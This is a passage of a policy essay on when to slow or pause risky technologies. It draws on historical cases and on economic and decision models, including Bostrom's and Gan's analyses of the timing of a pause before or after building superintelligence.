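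A slowdown can also outlast the reason for it. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, reports that until about 1970, nuclear plants became cheaper as countries built more of them. Opposition and regulation then slowed construction, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build cheaply and safely. Lifting the rules later cannot quickly restore the lost experience.

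A general slowdown would bring losses like these in many fields at once. By Clancy's estimate, every dollar cut from basic research would lose about $70 in benefits. A slowdown would also delay vaccines and safer reactors along with the dangers they protect against.

### Technologies that people held back

Grace thinks history shows that people will hold back a valuable technology for a long time, although some take the losses as proof that nobody will. She lists technologies that she believes people have slowed over safety or ethical concerns, including nuclear power, fracking, human cloning and gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

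Countries have sometimes held back without a treaty. Grace notes that countries barely pursue genetic changes to human embryos, although such changes might make them more competitive, and that China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. More than 30 countries have started or considered nuclear weapons programmes, and most gave them up. The record may understate how often countries hold back, because people remember the weapons that governments built better than those they abandoned at the planning stage.

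Economic pressure can also be weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial infections killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list from the research group where Grace works, estimates what was at stake in three cases. It estimates that countries that held back nuclear power lost $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Cooling the planet artificially, for example with particles that reflect sunlight, could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. The third case is challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The list estimates that using them against Covid-19 would have saved 100,000 to a million lives, while Korzekwa writes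 more cautiously of "many thousands".

Korzekwa's biggest doubt about these cases is whether the people who held back had much to gain. If a country replaces coal with nuclear power, its citizens breathe cleaner air, but the company that owns the reactor can't charge them for it. A company may readily abandon a technology that would be worth a trillion dollars to the public if its own share is small. AI companies expect to keep much more of the value they create, so they may be harder to restrain.

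Some of this restraint also depended on very few people. A small community can maintain a taboo with little effort, but one respected member can end it. Climate scientists mostly avoided research on cooling the planet until Paul Crutzen, a prominent colleague, published a paper on it in 2006. Within two years the number of papers on the subject had risen more than twentyfold.

Grace's examples are good evidence that not every profitable technology is inevitable, but each concerns a particular technology, so they do not show that anyone could slow knowledge as a whole. Partial restraint also works best when damage adds up gradually. A country that builds half as many reactors has roughly half the risk of an accident, but if one experiment could end civilisation, stopping half the laboratories that want to run it may not be enough.

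### Freedom of inquiry

Slowing knowledge would also restrict inquiry that people value for its own sake, a loss that economists do not measure. Joy acknowledged that people have sought knowledge since ancient times and that his society treats open access to information as a basic value. He quoted Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientific work on the first atomic bomb. Oppenheimer said in November 1945 that nobody could be a scientist without believing that knowledge, and the power it gives, had value in itself. By 1948, Oppenheimer said that physicists had "known sin". Joy concluded that if unlimited inquiry clearly threatened human survival, people would have to reconsider even the value they place on knowledge.

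Free inquiry is also useful because it lets people discover that those in charge are wrong. If only a few officials may study a danger, it is hard for anyone else to find out whether the officials have exaggerated it or missed something worse. Bostrom's imagined ban on nuclear physics is an extreme case. The government could not explain the ban without revealing the dangerous knowledge, so the public would have to accept the end of a whole science on trust.

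The freedom to ask a question does not include permission to answer it by any method. For forty years, American health officials studied Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, and left them untreated. After the public learned of this, Congress passed a law in 1974 that led to ethics boards for research on people. These boards can forbid a study that would harm its subjects, and few scientists regard this as an attack on free thought. By the same reasoning, a government can forbid an experiment that endangers people who never agreed to take part.

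But rules like these tend to spread to harmless work. Grace guesses that ethics and privacy rules took up more than half the effort of a harmless survey she ran. A general slowdown would burden harmless work by design, because it would apply to astronomers as much as to people who alter viruses.

How much freedom people would lose depends on how knowledge is slowed. A scientist who loses a grant can still think, speak and publish, and nobody has a right to unlimited public money. A licensing requirement takes away more, because an official can stop even privately funded work. A general ban on publishing would take away the most, and it would also stop researchers from warning people about dangers they had found.

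## Choose when to slow and when to resume

Society loses something with every year of restraint, whether the restraint covers one experiment or a whole field. A delay is worth that loss only if people use the time to learn or build something that makes the technology safer. Waiting is more valuable when the harm would be irreversible, which was Sunstein's reason for accepting some loss to keep options open.

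### When a year's wait pays

Suppose a new technology is either ruinous or harmless, and people can adopt it now or study it for a year first. Let p be the chance that it is ruinous, L the loss if it is, and B the benefit of a year's use. Let q be the chance that a year's study would reveal the danger in time, if there is one. Waiting prevents an expected loss of q × p × L. If the technology is harmless, waiting gives up a year's benefit, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × B. Waiting therefore pays if

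q × p × L > (1 − p) × B

For example, if p is 2%, L is 200 and B is 1, the year's study must have at least a 0.98/4, or about 25%, chance of revealing the danger. The table shows how that figure changes with the size of the loss and the chance of ruin.

| Loss, in years of benefit | q needed if p is 2% | q needed if p is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Waiting never pays | 45% |
| 50 | 98% | 18% |
| 200 | 25% | 4.5% |
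| 1,000 | 4.9% | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.09% |

When the possible loss is very large, even research that is unlikely to succeed can justify a delay. But the case for waiting weakens each time a good study finds nothing. Suppose a year's study has a 50% chance (q) of finding any danger that remains hidden. If the first year finds nothing, p falls from 2% to about 1%. A second year would then require a q of at least 49%, so it is barely justified. If that year also finds nothing, p falls to about 0.5% and a third year would require a q of at least 98%, so people should go ahead.

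The rule assumes that a warning lets people avoid the whole loss, that studies never raise false alarms, and that waiting is safe. If people could reverse half the harm, L would fall to 100 and the required q would double to 49%. If waiting left people exposed to another danger with a 0.1% yearly chance of an equally large loss, the required q would be about 30%.

The rule can also mislead if people apply it one year at a time. With the original numbers, a three-year study with an 80% chance of finding the danger is worth doing, because it prevents an expected loss of 3.2 and causes a loss of 2.94. But it might look like a waste if people judged it after one year, when it had found nothing.

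### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study the same trade-off for a technology that could spread through a whole economy. Each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which some industries could not switch back. Each year without a disaster is evidence that one is less likely, so the best plan is to start with a few industries and add more as confidence grows.

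In their example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and if it is, the disaster comes after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using it would be stuck with damage worth one to five times their output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The switch to the new technology should take about 40 years if it grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 if it grows 1.8 points faster.

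Faster growth slows adoption for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so industries that can't stop using it would suffer growing losses. Growth also moves most of the technology's value into later years, so a short delay now gives up little of it.

But on the same numbers, the first industries should adopt the faster-growing technology after about nine years and the slower-growing one after about 18, because a large gain in productivity justifies some risk sooner. Adoption of the slower-growing technology overtakes that of the faster-growing one only after about 22 years. The 60-year figure also depends on a growth rate of 3.8%, which is very close to the model's 4% discount rate. If the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth calls for faster adoption.

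Acemoglu and Lensman would have the industries where a disaster would do the least damage adopt a new technology first, so that they can benefit while the others wait for evidence. Companies left to themselves may choose a different order. For example, AI that produces disinformation could be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for democracy. A uniform tax across industries would slow adoption but could not change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider letting low-risk industries decide when to adopt the technology while banning it in high-risk ones until a set date.

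### Learning by waiting or by using

In this model, people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and doubts that it applies to many of the harms people expect from AI. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples of harms that are hard to assess before people use the technology.

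If people can learn whether a technology is harmful only by using it, it may be worth adopting even when its expected harm exceeds its expected benefit. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 15% chance that it is harmful and also does 10 units of damage in each. Using it widely in the first period loses 0.5 on average, but people would then know whether it was harmful and could stop if it was. The chance to continue if it was harmless is worth about 0.77, with second-period benefits counted at 90% of their value, which more than makes up for the first-period loss. Adopting it would not be worthwhile if people could not stop using it.

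The two papers therefore suit different dangers. Gans's argument fits a bad teaching program, which schools can drop. Acemoglu and Lensman's fits a danger that laboratory work can reveal before release but that nobody could undo afterward. A danger that appears only in use and cannot be undone is harder to handle. People learn nothing about it by waiting, and a full trial could be fatal, so they can only keep the trial small enough to survive.

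A developer may also grow too confident because nothing has gone wrong yet. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) show that such a developer can stay just hopeful enough to take each next step, even when a regulator with the same evidence would stop. An ordinary tax on research may not prevent this, and the result can be arbitrarily bad. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend letting developers experiment freely up to a hard limit, which the regulator moves only when its own view of the danger changes.

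### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks what timing would be best for people alive now. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would lower everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old. They could then expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately would increase life expectancy if the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

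Waiting could be even better if the technology became safer in the meantime. The table uses the formula in Bostrom's appendix and assumes that a launch would initially have a 50% chance of killing everyone.

| Fall in the launch risk each year | Best wait | Risk accepted at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The best wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very slowly, people die waiting for little gain, and if it improves very fast, the safety work is soon done. Bostrom finds that the best wait is usually under ten years unless the starting risk is very high. It is longer if people are reluctant to risk the years they already have, and shorter if society gives priority to the old and the sick.

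These waits may be too short even for people alive now. The model uses a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which leaves everyone 40 years on average. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because so many people are young. At that death rate, with safety improving by 10% a year, launch would have to wait until the risk fell to about 6% instead of 19%. The acceptable risk would rise as today's population aged.

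Bostrom favours a late pause, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", because he expects safety research to become most productive once the AI system exists. Until then, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess what will carry over. Afterwards, they can test the real system before deployment and use it to help with the research. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and much slower progress after that. A pause of a few months or years once the system exists would achieve most of the safety gain. If a long pause came earlier, more people would die for each improvement in safety. In some of his scenarios, it is best to build the system quickly and then pause.

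He would let test results decide how long the pause lasts. In his model, a system's chance of failing a test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. A system whose risk stayed at 50% would pass three tests in a row 12.5% of the time, compared with 51% at a 20% risk and 73% at a 10% risk. Three tests would therefore usually expose a system with a 50% risk, but could not reliably separate a 20% risk from a 10% one.

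### The people Bostrom leaves out

The main objection is that Bostrom's calculation leaves out people not yet born. Suppose the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year until the launch. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait about 38 years, until the launch risk was just under 1%, while Bostrom's formula gives about nine years. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, also compares the danger of waiting with the danger of launching, and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

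Bostrom acknowledges that other considerations matter. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyse extinction risk too but left it out to limit the paper's length. One commenter feared that people would still quote the paper in support of acceleration. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads it as an argument for acceleration, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom replied to critics that he would not endorse the paper's viewpoint as a complete ethics, but thought it worth studying as one part of a more complicated view.

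Even people who count only the living may doubt that a pause should come so late. Gan models the 18 months between AI that fully automates programming and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. In this model, pausing capability research for a year at the start and using the freed computing power for safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. No later start does better, because safety knowledge gained early protects every later model. If stronger models triple the productivity of safety research and half of the earlier knowledge goes out of date, the best start moves to about month nine, but this lowers the risk by only about three percentage points more than an immediate start.

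The two models' conclusions differ partly because Bostrom's main models include the danger from AI only at launch, while Gan's also includes the danger of training and running a system beforehand. A late pause is therefore a good idea only if developers can keep the finished system contained while they study it. Gan's "early" pause still begins after AI can do all the programming, so the model gives little support for stopping years before there is anything relevant to study.

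### How pauses go wrong

A pause can begin too early for anyone to learn much from it. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have been wasted for this reason, and Bostrom adds that people might then refuse to pause later, when it would help. If researchers cannot name an experiment that the extra time would make possible, the pause may be too early. Delay without learning can also add danger. In Gan's model, if safety research achieves nothing, a limit on capability research that stretches the 18 months to 30 raises the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points, because people live with dangerous systems for longer.

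Developers can also evade a pause by moving to a country that has not joined it or by working in secret. If the rules exempt national security, the work may move to the armed forces, where outsiders see less of it and destructive uses get more attention. Possible signs of evasion include specialists leaving for organisations the rules don't cover and equipment disappearing from the records.

When restrictions apply to only one part of a technology, the rest may keep advancing and cause a surge once the restrictions end. If the computing available to AI companies doubles every six months, a company that pauses for a year resumes with four times as much. A growing stock of idle chips or unused methods is a warning sign of such a surge. The surge could reduce risk by getting people through the dangerous levels sooner. In Gan's model, a year's pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe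 by almost five percentage points even if nobody learns anything. But if haste makes each step more dangerous, the surge could cancel the benefit of the pause.

Some pauses never end. Bostrom compares this with a swimmer who keeps putting off entering cold water. The people in charge may also be healthy enough to prefer waiting, and by the time they are old, younger people with the same preference may have replaced them. If officials repeatedly extend a pause without new evidence, or cannot say what finding would end it, it is becoming a permanent ban. A pause is least likely to become permanent when the leading company pauses alone, since it ends once a rival catches up, and most likely under a strict worldwide ban, because no country would be left to show that the work could be safe.

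### What a sound pause needs

Suppose scientists want to release a gene drive to wipe out a mosquito species that carries malaria, but worry that the drive could spread to other species. Before they pause, they should settle four things.

1. They need a trigger, such as finding the gene in a second species during sealed trials. It is easier to agree on one before anyone has money or a reputation at stake. Somebody also has to be able to detect it, which is one reason Winter and Bullock want governments to build expertise early.
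2. A work plan should name the experiments, who will pay for them and how likely they are to reveal the danger. This is the q in the rule for waiting. In this case the plan might be two years of cage trials with every related local species.
3. Outsiders need a way to check compliance. Laboratories could register their modified mosquitoes, and inspectors could set traps nearby to detect a secret or accidental release.
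4. The condition for ending the pause should cover good and bad results. If no related species picks up the gene, the scientists could begin a trial on a remote island. If one does, they would abandon that design but remain free to work on others.

Safety work can sometimes be done without stopping capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers AI companies that do more safety research by giving customers less computing, while capability research continues at full speed. If customers give up the equivalent of about two months' service and much of the extra research comes early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. Among the policies Gan tested, also slowing capability research lowered that chance by less than one more percentage point when customers gave up the same amount. The slowdown would help more if customers gave up more.

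The condition for ending a pause is the hardest to write because nobody knows how long the safety research will take. A pause with a fixed end date may end before the technology is safe, and one that lasts until a safety standard is met may run much longer than planned. In Gan's example, keeping the monthly risk below a set limit delays AI by 12 months if safety research is as productive as expected, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 if it is a quarter as productive. In the two slower cases, a country whose rival is a year behind could not stay below the limit without losing its lead.

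A regulator could combine a safety standard with a review date, and let the pause end on that date unless someone can show that more time would probably reveal or fix something. It could then raise the limit in steps. *Technology Speed Limits* recommends a moving cap of this kind. It adds that this is the only policy with the same worst-case guarantee that regulators would still have reason to follow later. The seven-month pause before Asilomar also ended in stages.

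Developers should also control their speed when they resume. In Gan's scenario, an AI company that had paused for a year could return to its original pace by using an eighth of its computing for capability research instead of half, and could spend much of the rest on safety. If it went back to using half, it would move faster than if it had never paused.
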